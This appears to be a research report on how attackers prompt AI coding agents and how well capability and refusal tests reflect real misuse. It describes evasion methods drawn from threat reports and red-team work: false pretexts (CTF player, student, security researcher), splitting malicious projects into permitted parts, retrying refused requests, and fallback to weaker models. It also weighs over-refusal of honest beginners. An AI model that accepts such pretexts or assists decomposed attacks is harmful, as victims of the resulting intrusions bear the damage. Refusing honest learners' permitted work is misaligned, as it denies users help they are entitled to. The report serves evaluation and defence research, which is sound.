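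Several experienced operators also asked for outcomes and left the methods to the model, so this way of giving instructions doesn't reliably indicate low skill. The Chinese espionage group that Anthropic caught in September 2025, and called highly sophisticated, chose the targets and left most of the work to Claude Code. The extortionist probably had experience and mostly asked for outcomes. APT28's prompts describe the information to collect and leave the choice of commands to the model.

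Naming a method doesn't prove expertise either. Mayoral-Vilches counted 4,532 known software flaws that CAI users had mentioned by catalog number. Scanning tools print these numbers, so a novice can copy one into a prompt, ask the agent to exploit that flaw, and appear to have chosen the method themselves.

It can also be hard to tell which kind of request an operator made. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case from the September 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, in which a thief planned, built and ran a campaign in less than six hours and stole thousands of passwords and other credentials. The thief used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions that let the AI manage the scanning, fix problems and change internet addresses without help. An investigator who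 recovered only the prompt might see a request for an outcome and miss the method set out in the instructions. Even with both, the investigator couldn't tell from the text whether the thief had written it.

How much someone asks for at once can't be used to tell novices from experts, because it depends heavily on what their tool can do. An expert with a good agent has little reason to specify each step.

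A narrower, more promising claim is that an expert can ask for a particular method when a request for an outcome fails. The Mexican intruder corrected Claude during attacks, and the Russian espionage operator rewrote the saved instruction that had caused a problem. The FortiGate operator often moved on instead. This is consistent with low skill, but the comparison includes only one low-skill operator, who may also have had good business reasons to move on.

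### Who keeps going, and at what

Nearly everyone in the table persisted with a project. The novice and the ransomware seller added features over several rounds, and the FortiGate campaign lasted for weeks. But people who give up early rarely appear in threat reports, so the cases show only that some novices persisted.

The evidence of low skill is stronger for the FortiGate operator than for the Mexican intruder, but the FortiGate operator gave up on individual targets sooner. Although their aims differed, the comparison does not support the claim that novices persist.

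Much less is known about how novices respond to refusals. No case with moderately good evidence of low skill includes a refusal. The ransomware seller comes closest, but Anthropic hasn't published what this person did after each refusal. Google Threat Intelligence Group gives much clearer examples, but of state-backed groups. A user linked to China asked Google's model Gemini to find weaknesses in a system they had already broken into, and Gemini declined. The user asked again with a pretext, got useful help, and, having learned what worked, used the same pretext for other attacks.

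Message counts can be misleading here too. According to the May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), APT45, a North Korean group, sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and check whether attacks on them worked, which Google took as a sign of automation. When a program keeps sending requests after a failure, that is little evidence of the operator's determination, because the operator only had to decide to leave it running.

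Researchers could probably answer part of this question from the CAI logs. The word "error" appears in them about 2.4 million times, and each log shows what the user asked next. Mayoral-Vilches hasn't published how often people retried, changed approach or stopped. Alias Robotics shares the data only with partners and selected customers, so few outside researchers can check this.

There is good evidence that experienced operators keep trying after a refusal, but almost no evidence either way for people who were probably novices.

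### Pretexts, omissions and plain statements

Misusers often hide their purpose by lying to the model or by asking only for a harmless-looking part of the task. The extortionist, the Mexican intruder and the Chinese espionage group all claimed to be doing legitimate security work. The skilled malware developers in OpenAI's cases relied more on omission.

Google Threat Intelligence Group found two other common types of pretext. The user linked to China posed as a player in a capture-the-flag competition. An Iranian state-backed group, TEMP.Zagros, posed as a student with a final project or as someone writing a paper on security. A person in any of these roles would have an innocent reason to ask how an attack works.

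Many people also really have these roles. Google points out that the competition prompts would have been harmless from a real player. The phrase "CTF challenge" (CTF is short for capture-the-flag) occurs 2.7 million times in the CAI dataset. Most of the people who wrote those prompts were presumably taking part in one, so treating the phrase as a warning sign would flag many more players than spies.

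In its May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes users who also gave the model a role. One group, UNC2814, told Gemini to act as a security expert and added a false story about researching a device. ynet reports that Iranian users asked models to be energy analysts or specialists in psychological warfare. Google treats expert roles as part of an attempt to get around safeguards. However, many honest users also tell a model to act as an expert because they hope for a better answer, so the role itself, unlike the false story, doesn't hide anything.

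Operators who hide their purpose once don't always hide it consistently. TEMP.Zagros asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the group. The extortionist also seems to have stated the real aim during sessions, judging by Anthropic's simulated summaries. At least one CAI user, if the session was genuine, gave no pretext.

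Many tasks don't need one. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that misusers mostly use AI as ordinary users do, for research and troubleshooting. The North Korean workers' coding questions are an example.

Of the four generalizations, this one has the most support, but only for requests that a model would probably refuse if it knew the purpose. Nearly all the well-documented pretexts come from state-backed groups or people who probably had experience, so the evidence isn't about novices. A novice could easily copy a pretext, or might type a criminal plan into a chat without thinking that anyone would object. The published cases don't show which is more common.

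### Language, haste and the agent's design

Several features that make an operator look unskilled have better explanations. Awkward English and terse messages can come from writing in a second language or in a hurry, as the North Korean workers may have done. Basic questions can come from experts working outside their specialty. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group found a suspected Chinese hacker who used Gemini for several stages of an intrusion and needed help with cloud systems, including Kubernetes, which is also the subject of a question in one of the simulated North Korean messages.

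The agent's design can explain even more, because an operator whose software supplies the instructions has little to type, whatever their skill. The newest *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from November 16, describes attackers moving from basic prompts to frameworks that run several agents. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), financially motivated criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups have experimented with such tools.

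Google also found a server whose software compared web applications before and after a security update, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, then wrote and launched an attack on it. Nobody had to approve each attack or type a request for it. In its September report, Google had said it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. For an operator like this, the number and length of messages now depend mostly on the software.

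The features that low skill explains better are harder to find in a single prompt. One is accepting answers that a competent person would reject, as the North Korean workers did when they read ChatGPT's mistakes aloud in interviews. Another is being unable to repair or replace a failed plan, which AWS inferred about the FortiGate operator. Haste could occasionally produce either. Help Net Security reports that after the makers of PHP, a widely used programming language, fixed two serious flaws in October 2026, people published hundreds of AI-written attacks that didn't work. Some of them probably couldn't tell that the attacks failed, and others may not have checked.

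Researchers can spot a run of uncorrected mistakes only if they have the model's answers and the operator's next messages. Opening prompts alone, however many, would leave out most of the evidence of the operator's skill.

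## Whether capability tests instruct agents as novices do

Companies and government institutes run capability tests to learn what a model could do for an attacker. Their testers sometimes give an agent a goal as plain as one a novice would type. But they usually also provide good tools, a target they know has a weakness, and a way to tell when the agent has succeeded. A novice attacking a real company can download the tools but lacks the rest.

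### What testers give the agent

Bakker and Hastings (2025), in *Autonomous Penetration Testing*, tested GPT-4o, a model now long out of date, but their small test is a useful example because they printed the full instructions. They connected the model to Bandit, a set of beginners' puzzles in which each level hides a password on a practice server. They told it that it was using security techniques to find the password, that it should reply only with a command, and that it would then see the server's output. They then gave it the puzzle's own instructions. A program ran each command and returned the result until the password appeared or someone stopped it.

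GPT-4o solved 18 of the 25 levels that worked with this program, and two more after the researchers added a hint about a filename. Human players could work out which file mattered because its name contained the number of the next level, but nobody had told GPT-4o which level it was on. Some of the other failures had more to do with the scaffolding, which opened a new session for every command, so the model kept losing its place among the folders.

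Government tests in 2026 are much harder. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty and simulated networks that an agent has to attack from start to finish. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step intrusion into a simulated company in two of ten attempts. AISI also estimates the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model can finish alone 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI set a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, for this estimate. AISI's *Incident Report* calls the institute's testing conditions "deliberately permissive" because agents can use the open internet and some safety filters are off.

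Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, ran a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest at a university and tested AI agents on the same 17 puzzles. Each agent received a puzzle's name, description, category, point value and files, just as the human players did. It worked without help and had up to three attempts, with a bigger budget each time ($3, $5 and $10 for Claude Sonnet 4.5).

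*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization RAND, describes the test that came closest to a novice's instructions. The researchers gave Claude Code straightforward prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process hung. With Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. But the people typing the prompts were researchers who knew each challenge had a solution.

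That knowledge matters in most capability tests, because testers need an answer they can check. In one Anthropic test, the model looks for 1,829 already published software flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A novice looking at a real company's software doesn't know whether it has any flaws to find, and may not be able to tell a real flaw from a false alarm.

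Testers may also use a version of the model that a novice can't get. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that the company tests Mythos to see the underlying abilities and Fable to see what the public gets. Fable blocks requests such as those to write attack code and passes them to an older model.

A test that gives an agent only a short goal can still resemble real misuse. One of the two ways a model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" rating for hacking is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal." A novice could write that kind of instruction. Tests and real misuse differ more in the facts that come with the goal and in what happens after the agent replies.

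### One harmless task, asked four ways

Suppose someone has 4,000 family photos in one folder and wants a coding agent to sort them by year.

| Way of asking | What the person gives the agent | What the agent has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Bare outcome | "Sort my photos by year" | Where the photos are, which date to trust, whether to move or copy them |
| Pasted error | An error message about a photo with no date, and the word "fix" | Whether to skip that photo, guess its date or ask |
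| Instruction file plus short goal | "Do Grandma's photos," with a file that says to work on copies, use the date the camera recorded and list any photo without one | Which folder is Grandma's, and what to do about anything the file doesn't cover |
| Expert specification | The folder's location, the same rules about dates and copies, a rule for duplicate names, and a request to check that no photos went missing | How to write the code |

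A good agent could probably do most of the job from the bare request, since it can search for the folder and read the dates itself. Scanned prints would cause trouble, because the only date on a scan may be the day someone made it. An agent that accepts any date it finds could file a 1968 wedding under 2021. The folders would look neat, so the person might not open them and find the mistake for months.

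The specification prevents this mistake because its writer knew that some photos would have no camera date. A novice could get the same result by noticing that the wedding photos were in the wrong place and complaining about it. Their first prompt would still be worse than the expert's, but the difference would matter less.

Prompts in capability tests combine features of the bare request and the specification. Testers often name an outcome and leave the method to the agent, but they also say where the target is and set a check that only a correct answer will pass.

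### The elicitation gap, and what retrying does to it

The elicitation gap is the success rate with expert prompts minus the success rate with naive prompts, on the same tasks, with the same model and tools. If the agent sorts the photos correctly 60% of the time when given the specification and 20% of the time when given the bare request, the gap is 40 percentage points.

People can also retry. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Five tries with the bare request give 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, and five with the specification give about 99%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 32. A single-attempt test therefore overstates the disadvantage of a novice who can easily retry.

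GPT-5.5 also succeeded in 20% of its attempts (two of ten), so the same formula gives it a 67% chance of getting through AISI's simulated company within five tries. But ten attempts is a small sample. The true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 56%, which would put the chance of success within five tries between 12% and 98%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. An average success rate of 20% might mean that every task has a one-in-five chance, or that one task in five always works and the others never do. In the second case, retrying a failed task achieves nothing. Failures can also make later attempts harder, because a real target may lock the account or somebody may notice.

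Asking again in the same chat is a particularly poor way to retry, because the model's earlier wrong answers remain in its context. Some of the weakest players in Tang and colleagues' contest repeatedly pasted in a whole puzzle without adding anything. This worked 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novice users overall. The comparison makes retrying look somewhat worse than it is, since people mostly retry puzzles they have already failed to solve.

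Earlier attempts can also help. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model build on another model's progress against the same target, which saved time and money. An attacker returning to a partly compromised system could benefit in the same way.

The arithmetic also holds only if the person can recognize a success. In a capture-the-flag contest, the flag shows whether an attempt succeeded, but the photo owner has five sets of folders and no easy way to tell which one is right.

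### Novices in hacking trials

Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND ran a randomized trial commissioned by AISI with 157 people, half of whom had AI tools. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports that AI made no statistically significant difference in most comparisons. Participants attempted three attacks, each with several stages. Almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI.

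On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Most of the novices' gain came in the first few questions, so AI seems to have helped them start the attack but not finish it.

Sperisen and colleagues later gave these challenges to Claude Code. People in the original trial had eight hours and used chatbots from around August 2025, while the agent needed less than an hour per challenge. The models had improved, an agent had replaced the chatbot, and no novice took part. The two studies can't show which change mattered most, but any account of what novices can do that relies on the first trial alone is out of date.

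Tang and colleagues studied 41 of the players in the university contest and logged 2,299 messages between players and a chat assistant. Players who had already solved more than five security puzzles with AI succeeded at 62% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, while less experienced players succeeded at 27%.

That 35-point difference is the closest these trials come to measuring an elicitation gap, since everyone had access to the same models. It probably overstates the effect of prompting, because someone who has solved many puzzles with AI is likely to be better at puzzles too, and because people chose which tasks to bring.

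Experts and novices often began the same way, most commonly by pasting in the puzzle and adding something like "solve this." Experienced users were more likely to then work through the problem with the model step by step, and the strongest players added their own observations, such as that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose. Players who knew little about security gave less context and then spent a long time refining ideas that couldn't work, and some just kept asking for the flag.

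Hardly any players checked the assistant's suggestions. They took a median of 23 seconds to run a suggested command and paste back the output, and they rejected fewer than 1% of the commands. A coding agent can run commands and read their output without a player. The best agent would have come second in the contest, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 third, using models that the human players also had.

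One player with no security experience did unusually well by asking the assistant to explain things and then using the explanations in later requests. They finished second among the complete beginners and said afterward that the hardest part was not knowing what to ask.

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, reports 101 attempts by 38 novices at simple attack tasks. People with AI-written code got 0.88 of a step further on average than people with only the internet, with an uncertainty range of 0.16 to 1.71. Weaker performers gained the most, but the code may not account for all of that gain, because people who do badly once tend to do better the next time anyway. The trial seems to measure the value of the code more than the novices' skill in asking for it.

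Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, found the opposite pattern in a three-day contest with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that elite teams with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks as elite teams without it, while less skilled teams had weaker results. Hack The Box says the benefits depend on how well people direct the agents and check their output. That may be true, but the company has a commercial interest in that conclusion. RAND assigned AI access at random, so its results are better evidence about who gains, even though the difference it found between novices and technical users was tentative.

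### What novices did badly in a biology study

The most detailed study of how novices use models is *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). It tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, using eight sets of difficult problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten of them, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and film, alternated between using AI models and using only the web. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They usually did one set each, either with models or without.

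Models raised the novices' accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of being right. Novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices could spend up to an hour and a half on a task.

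More surprisingly, models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a set of questions about laboratory techniques, the best model got 49% right and novices with models got 25%. On another set, the scores were 61% and 42%. The researchers gave the models working alone just the questions, without elaborate prompts. Many novices would therefore have scored higher by pasting in the question and accepting the best model's answer, although they had no way of knowing which model was best.

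Zhang and colleagues cataloged 28 features of the novices' work, 21 as yes-or-no codes and seven as numerical measures such as word count. About 80% of the novices with models asked for direct answers at some point. About 83% tried to verify what a model told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. These percentages fit a group of 77, which is more people than the study had, so they probably count some participants more than once.

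Novices were also badly overconfident. Those with models who said they were 100% sure were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for equally confident novices without models. Those with models may also have misjudged how the models helped them. Only 12% rated error detection as the models' most useful contribution, but the researchers' analysis suggests that correcting major errors was a likely reason for the improvement.

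The catalog is less helpful on how novices phrase prompts, because the researchers based it mostly on participants' written answers and comments. Some participants had also tested models or practiced prompt engineering before, so they were not beginners at using AI, even though they were new to biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week laboratory trial in which all 153 participants had four hours of training in using models before the researchers divided them into groups.

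The contest results suggest that experience with AI helps people who know little about security. Among players with little security knowledge, 64% of those who had experience with AI reached intermediate or high scores, while 85% of those who had none solved one puzzle or none. A trial that recruits people who already use AI well, or trains its participants first, may therefore overestimate what a complete beginner would achieve. It could still be a fair guide to what criminals who use these tools every day can do.

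### Does an expert's result cover novices too?

Testers have a sensible reason for using the best prompts they can write. They want an upper bound, meaning a level of performance that no misuser would exceed. If the model can't do something dangerous with an expert's help, the argument goes, it can't do it for a novice either. That conclusion depends on three premises:

1. Experts' prompts and scaffolding get at least as much out of a model as a novice's would.
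2. Anything a novice would need the model to do is at least as hard as the test.
3. A novice contributes nothing useful that the test leaves out.

Experts usually do get more out of a model. When AISI used coding agents to look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems, the methods that took more human work gave more conclusive results. But specialist scaffolding can also make a model perform worse. In the university contest, two agents that researchers had designed for such puzzles did much worse than Claude Code, which anyone can install, because their restricted tools couldn't adapt when something unexpected happened. A tester who relied on those agents would have set the upper bound on capability too low.

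The premise about difficulty is weaker. Real networks may have people watching them, which makes an attack harder, and most tests leave this out. But plenty of real targets, such as the firewalls with weak passwords in the FortiGate campaign, are much easier to attack than the company in AISI's 32-step simulation. A model could fail that simulation every time and still help someone do a lot of damage to easier targets.

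The biology study provides weak evidence against the premise that novices contribute nothing. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems, novices with models got 28% right, while the best model alone got 21%. The evidence is weak because the study used only 18 of these questions, a few participants found some of them posted online, and the models might have scored higher with better prompts.

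A person can also help an agent by staying around. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that agents sometimes failed to recover from simple errors without human intervention, according to TechInformed. Restarting a hung program doesn't take much expertise. AISI's results with GPT-5.5 show that newer agents need this help less often, but a test with a fixed budget and a few attempts could still miss what someone achieves by coming back every evening for six weeks.

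Even a sound upper bound is informative only when the model fails. When the model succeeds, the test shows that an expert could get the result, but not whether a novice could. Tests now usually have this problem. Sperisen and colleagues think capture-the-flag tests may be close to saturation, meaning that models solve nearly everything in them. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model succeeded in all the short network attack challenges, but in only 52% of the challenges about evading detection.

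Free attack frameworks probably make an expert's test results a better guide to what a novice could achieve, because both can use the same scaffolding. Good coding agents may have a similar effect. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a man who gave Claude vague instructions and let it work out the details.

Measuring the elicitation gap would require giving the same agent both experts' and novices' prompts for the same tasks, and none of these trials did that. Testers could do it fairly easily by collecting opening prompts from real beginners. Keeping the beginners involved after that, so that they had to decide whether the agent had succeeded and what to ask for next, would be harder but more useful.

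## Whether refusal tests resemble real misuse

The best-documented refusal tests for coding agents send one harmful request and record whether the agent declines. Few of the operators in threat reports worked that way. The others used false stories, saved files and partial tasks, and some tried again after a refusal. However, blunt test prompts may resemble those of novices who gave up when the model refused and so never appear in a threat report.

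### From AgentHarm to the 2026 system cards

An early example is AgentHarm, which Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues published in 2024. It has 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Each task takes several steps, which the agent carries out with simulated tools. Every task has four versions, which vary in how much detail the prompt gives and whether it names the tools to use.

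AgentHarm measures both whether an agent refuses and how much of the task it completes, using a checklist written for that task. An agent that agrees to help and then does the task badly therefore gets a low harm score. But each task comes in a single English message, with no follow-up.

Developers have since built their own tests. Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, refused all 150 malicious coding requests in one Anthropic test, according to the news article *Anthropic’s new model is its latest frontier in the AI agent battle*. The model did worse on a separate test in Claude Code. An early 2026 Anthropic system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety) lists both tests, but the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists only the Claude Code one. Anthropic probably dropped the first test because its models had stopped failing it.

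The Claude Code test has 61 malicious prompts, including requests for malware and for software to monitor people without their consent. Another 61 prompts are requests Claude should help with, such as checking a website for weaknesses. Anthropic runs each prompt ten times with Claude Code's standard tools and without the extra safeguards that users may encounter. Mythos 5.1 refused in 90.3% of the malicious runs and helped in 98.4% of the others. Opus 5 refused less often (83.6%) and helped slightly more often (99.7%).

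As with capability tests, the average compliance rate doesn't show whether retrying would work. If Claude complied about one time in ten with every malicious prompt, a misuser who tried five times independently would have about a 40% chance of getting help. If it always complied with about six prompts and never with the rest, resending a refused prompt would never work. Anthropic could publish the rate for each prompt without revealing the prompts' wording.

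Anthropic doesn't explain where these prompts came from, but it says the 600 prompts in its election test, half of them harmful, follow "patterns observed in real usage." OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, on difficult requests taken from real use and from people trying to defeat its safeguards. In some scenarios, the danger came from the wider context rather than an explicit request. OpenAI reports that Astra handled the requests more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. But real use includes everyone who uses OpenAI's models, so criminals may not have written any of the test requests.

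### Six points of comparison

The table compares AgentHarm and Anthropic's Claude Code test with the disclosed cases. Anthropic describes its prompts but does not publish them, so parts of the comparison are inferred.

| Point | Single-prompt tests | Disclosed cases | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated intent | The request itself breaks the rules | Often a pretext or a harmless-looking part, occasionally a plain statement | Partial |
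| Length and completeness | One self-contained task | From vague one-line questions to a full brief with a network map | Partial |
| Standing context | Standard tools and settings | Instruction files, reference documents, notes on each victim | Poor |
| Turns and sessions | One message, with a fresh start each time | Up to 1,088 prompts over 34 sessions | Poor |
| Language | English in AgentHarm, unstated for Claude Code | Spanish, Chinese, Korean and weak English, among others | Poor for AgentHarm |
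| After a refusal or failure | The test ends | Rephrasing, trying another model, dropping a method or a target | Poor |

Refusal tests may resemble some real novices most closely in their stated intent, if Anthropic's remark about openly malicious people in its biology cases also applies to hacking. In that case, tests based only on the operators in threat reports would omit the crudest requests, which models still need to refuse.

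Anthropic also tests for weakness to pretexts, but in a separate automated audit of the model's behavior. In that audit, Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. The extortionist and the Mexican intruder both made such claims. But Mythos 5.1 had the higher refusal rate in the Claude Code test, so someone who read only that result could easily conclude, wrongly, that it was harder to fool than Opus 5.

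No comparable result exists for standing context, such as an instruction file, an existing project or notes from earlier sessions. Anthropic's description of the Claude Code test mentions none of these. An instruction file could lower the refusal rate if it falsely claimed authorization, or raise it if it listed attack methods.

In the election tests, Mythos 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.67% of single harmful messages but responded appropriately in only 90% of longer conversations. The two tests use different prompts, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap. In one conversation, the user kept rewording a request for a list of supporters with made-up identities. The model kept declining but described how to construct such a list while doing so, which a tester who counted only refusals would have missed.

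The language mismatch should be easier to fix, because Anthropic already runs some of its single-message tests in several languages. Imitating weak English is harder, because the published mistakes attributed to the North Korean workers may not be their own.

Anthropic does have a test that simulates a persistent user. An AI model with no safety training plays a skilled human tester and can call the model under test up to 400 times. It can see when the safeguards have blocked a request, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A program then checks whether the tester model achieved a specific goal in a sealed environment. This test imitates the Mexican intruder's persistence much better than a single prompt does, but it imitates a novice poorly, because a novice might not know why a request failed or what else to ask for.

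### Models that refuse the whole but help with the parts

Tests that use blunt requests may miss that a model refuses those but still helps with the same project in pieces. Fable 5.1's classifiers got top marks on Anthropic's test of whether they flag harmful hacking exchanges. Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired to attack the safeguards, then spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests.

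According to Anthropic, the safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective. But in ten sessions, the testers got useful material by asking for parts that were defensive or educational on their own, without showing Fable the target or the overall aim. Six of those sessions produced no working attack. The other four did, but only with a weaker model supplying the critical steps.

Anthropic says its policy allowed all those partial requests, and it expects that weaker models could produce comparable results by themselves. If so, Fable contributed very little to the attacks. But Anthropic reports no comparison that tests this prediction by having the testers try the same tasks without Fable.

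A test made of separate prompts would probably miss this problem, because each component of a malicious program could belong among the permitted requests, where helping counts as a success. A model could score perfectly on both halves of the Claude Code test by refusing to write the whole program and then helping with every component.

Splitting up a project like this probably takes skill, as in OpenAI's malware cases, and Trajectory Labs' successes also took a lot of manual work. A tester could give a real or simulated beginner access to both models to see whether the second model makes up for a lack of skill.

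An operator may still get help after a request is blocked. On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic says this makes Fable 5.1's performance on hacking tasks nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. A test that stopped at the block would miss any help Opus 4.8 gave.

### Refusing honest people who write like novices

Developers can also make the opposite mistake and train a model or its classifiers to refuse too much. On Claude Code's hacking-related tests, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

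Hacking safeguards can also interfere with unrelated work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands. The two are the same model, and Anthropic attributed the gap to Fable's hacking safeguards, although the affected tasks did not involve hacking.

Anthropic has since reduced the problem. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer hacking-related blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, while Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. If both are right, a large share of the earlier blocks were probably unnecessary.

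Even a low rate of refusing legitimate requests matters because nearly all users are honest. Suppose one in 1,000 requests is malicious, and a model refuses 90% of malicious requests and 1.6% of legitimate ones, the rate at which Mythos 5.1 failed to help in permitted runs. Out of 100,000 requests, it would refuse 90 malicious ones and about 1,600 legitimate ones. The real number of mistaken refusals should be lower, since most people's requests are much less related to hacking than Anthropic's test prompts.

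These mistakes may affect beginners more than professionals. A professional can explain why a test is authorized, while a student may paste in some code and ask what it does. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organizations can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. But a person learning security at home will probably be using Fable.

Anthropic's examples of permitted prompts mostly sound like security professionals wrote them, so a high score on them doesn't show how a model treats beginners. Testers could check this by adding vague but innocent questions about installing programs or fixing code. Some of these could resemble the North Korean workers' messages, which look harmless one at a time.

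Asking about the purpose before refusing would help some of these people. Anthropic says Sonnet 5 is more likely than its predecessor to raise concerns early, for instance by asking what a requested program is for. Both an honest beginner and an operator with a pretext can usually answer that question, so a test should include how the model responds to the answer.

### What a more faithful test would specify

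A tester could build a more realistic refusal test from a disclosed case by replacing the victims with simulated ones and writing down how the operator behaves. The FortiGate operator is a good candidate because the evidence of low skill is moderately strong, but the tester would still have to invent many of the details.

| Part of the test | What the case supports | What the tester would have to guess |
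|---|---|---|
| Operator profile | Runs standard tools but can't repair a failed attack | How much of the AI's output the operator understands |
| Standing context | Saved settings, scan results and earlier plans | Whether a public framework wrote some of the instructions |
| After a technical failure | Sometimes asks a second model, often moves to an easier target | How many attempts come first |
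| After a refusal | Nothing published | Whether the operator gives up, repeats the request or invents a pretext |
| Score | Networks entered and systems reached inside them | How much the operator could have done without AI |

Nobody knows how this operator responds to refusals, so the tester should run several versions and report them separately. In one, the operator would quit at the first refusal. In another, they might repeat the request, add a pretext or open a new session. Separate results would show whether the model stops the first operator but not the second, which is more useful to know than their average.

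A follow-up rule can be very simple. In ExploitBench, a capability test of attacks on a web browser's code, a program told the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early without full success. Mythos 5.1 averaged 12.61 of the test's 16 milestones with this prompting, up from 11.80 without it. A novice could send the same message. The gain was small, and because Anthropic had turned the safeguards off, the result doesn't show what the message would do after a refusal.

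An AI model could play the operator when the rules are more complicated. Anthropic's automated attacker already does this, but it plays an expert. A model playing a novice would have to avoid using most of its hacking knowledge, and it might diagnose an error that a real beginner would only complain about. Researchers could check the imitation by comparing the model's messages with those of real beginners doing harmless tasks.

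The score should cover everything the operator obtained over the whole campaign, including help from other models. A refusal rate for individual messages can be misleading when an operator needs several things and can keep asking. Suppose a project has five parts, the model refuses 90% of requests for each, and the operator tries up to 20 phrasings per part. If every attempt is independent, the operator has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of getting any given part and about a 52% chance of getting all five. This takes at most 100 messages, fewer than a tenth of the prompts in the Mexican intruder's log.

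As with capability tests, real attempts wouldn't be independent, and the developer might ban the account partway through. A realistic test would include bans and the possibility that the operator opens another account.

Anthropic has already built something like this for propaganda. In its simulation, a model runs a campaign of several weeks across made-up social media platforms that ban accounts and limit how often it can post. A version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios. Those scores measure capability, because this version was less inclined to refuse. Running the same simulation with the ordinary model would show how much of a campaign it completes before it declines, if it declines at all.

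### Secret logs, private data and stale tests

Outside researchers can't build many tests from real criminal conversations because developers and security companies keep most of the logs. Developers can use their own. To look for unnecessary blocks, Anthropic sampled hacking-related traffic from two older Claude models, had an AI model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how often Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked them. It also built a test from real user requests to find software flaws, including some requests that its policy forbids.

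Anthropic also uses what it learns from misuse to improve detection. Guru and colleagues say their study of 832 banned accounts led Anthropic to update its classifiers and expand the probes that look for signs of misuse inside the model. These changes help catch later misusers, but they don't measure whether Claude would refuse the banned users' requests.

OpenAI retrospectively tested its production safeguards against an incident at Hugging Face and concluded that they would have prevented it. That incident resulted from a model's own conduct, not a criminal user's, but developers could do the same for a threat report by rerunning the campaign against each new model in a simulation. Replaying the operator's old messages wouldn't be enough, because a new model would answer the first one differently and the second might no longer make sense.

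Testers could protect victims' privacy by swapping in invented companies and data, but the replacements would have to look real. If every password is obviously fake, the model may behave as though no one could be harmed.

The finished prompts could be as risky to publish as real ones. AgentHarm kept some of its tasks private. A developer could publish the type of operator, the number of sessions, the follow-up rules and the results, and let a body such as AISI examine the prompts. The public would have to trust the examiners, but it already has to trust Anthropic about the 122 prompts in its Claude Code test.

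Tests also go out of date, because operators change their tools and developers train models to do better on known weaknesses. Anthropic's test of harmful computer use has 112 tasks and hasn't changed since the Opus 5 card. Mythos 5.1 still refused only about 86% of them, so the test isn't too easy yet. But a fixed set of tasks can't include methods that criminals adopted after it was written. If the developer changes the tasks, results for old and new models are comparable only if it reruns the old models on the new tasks.

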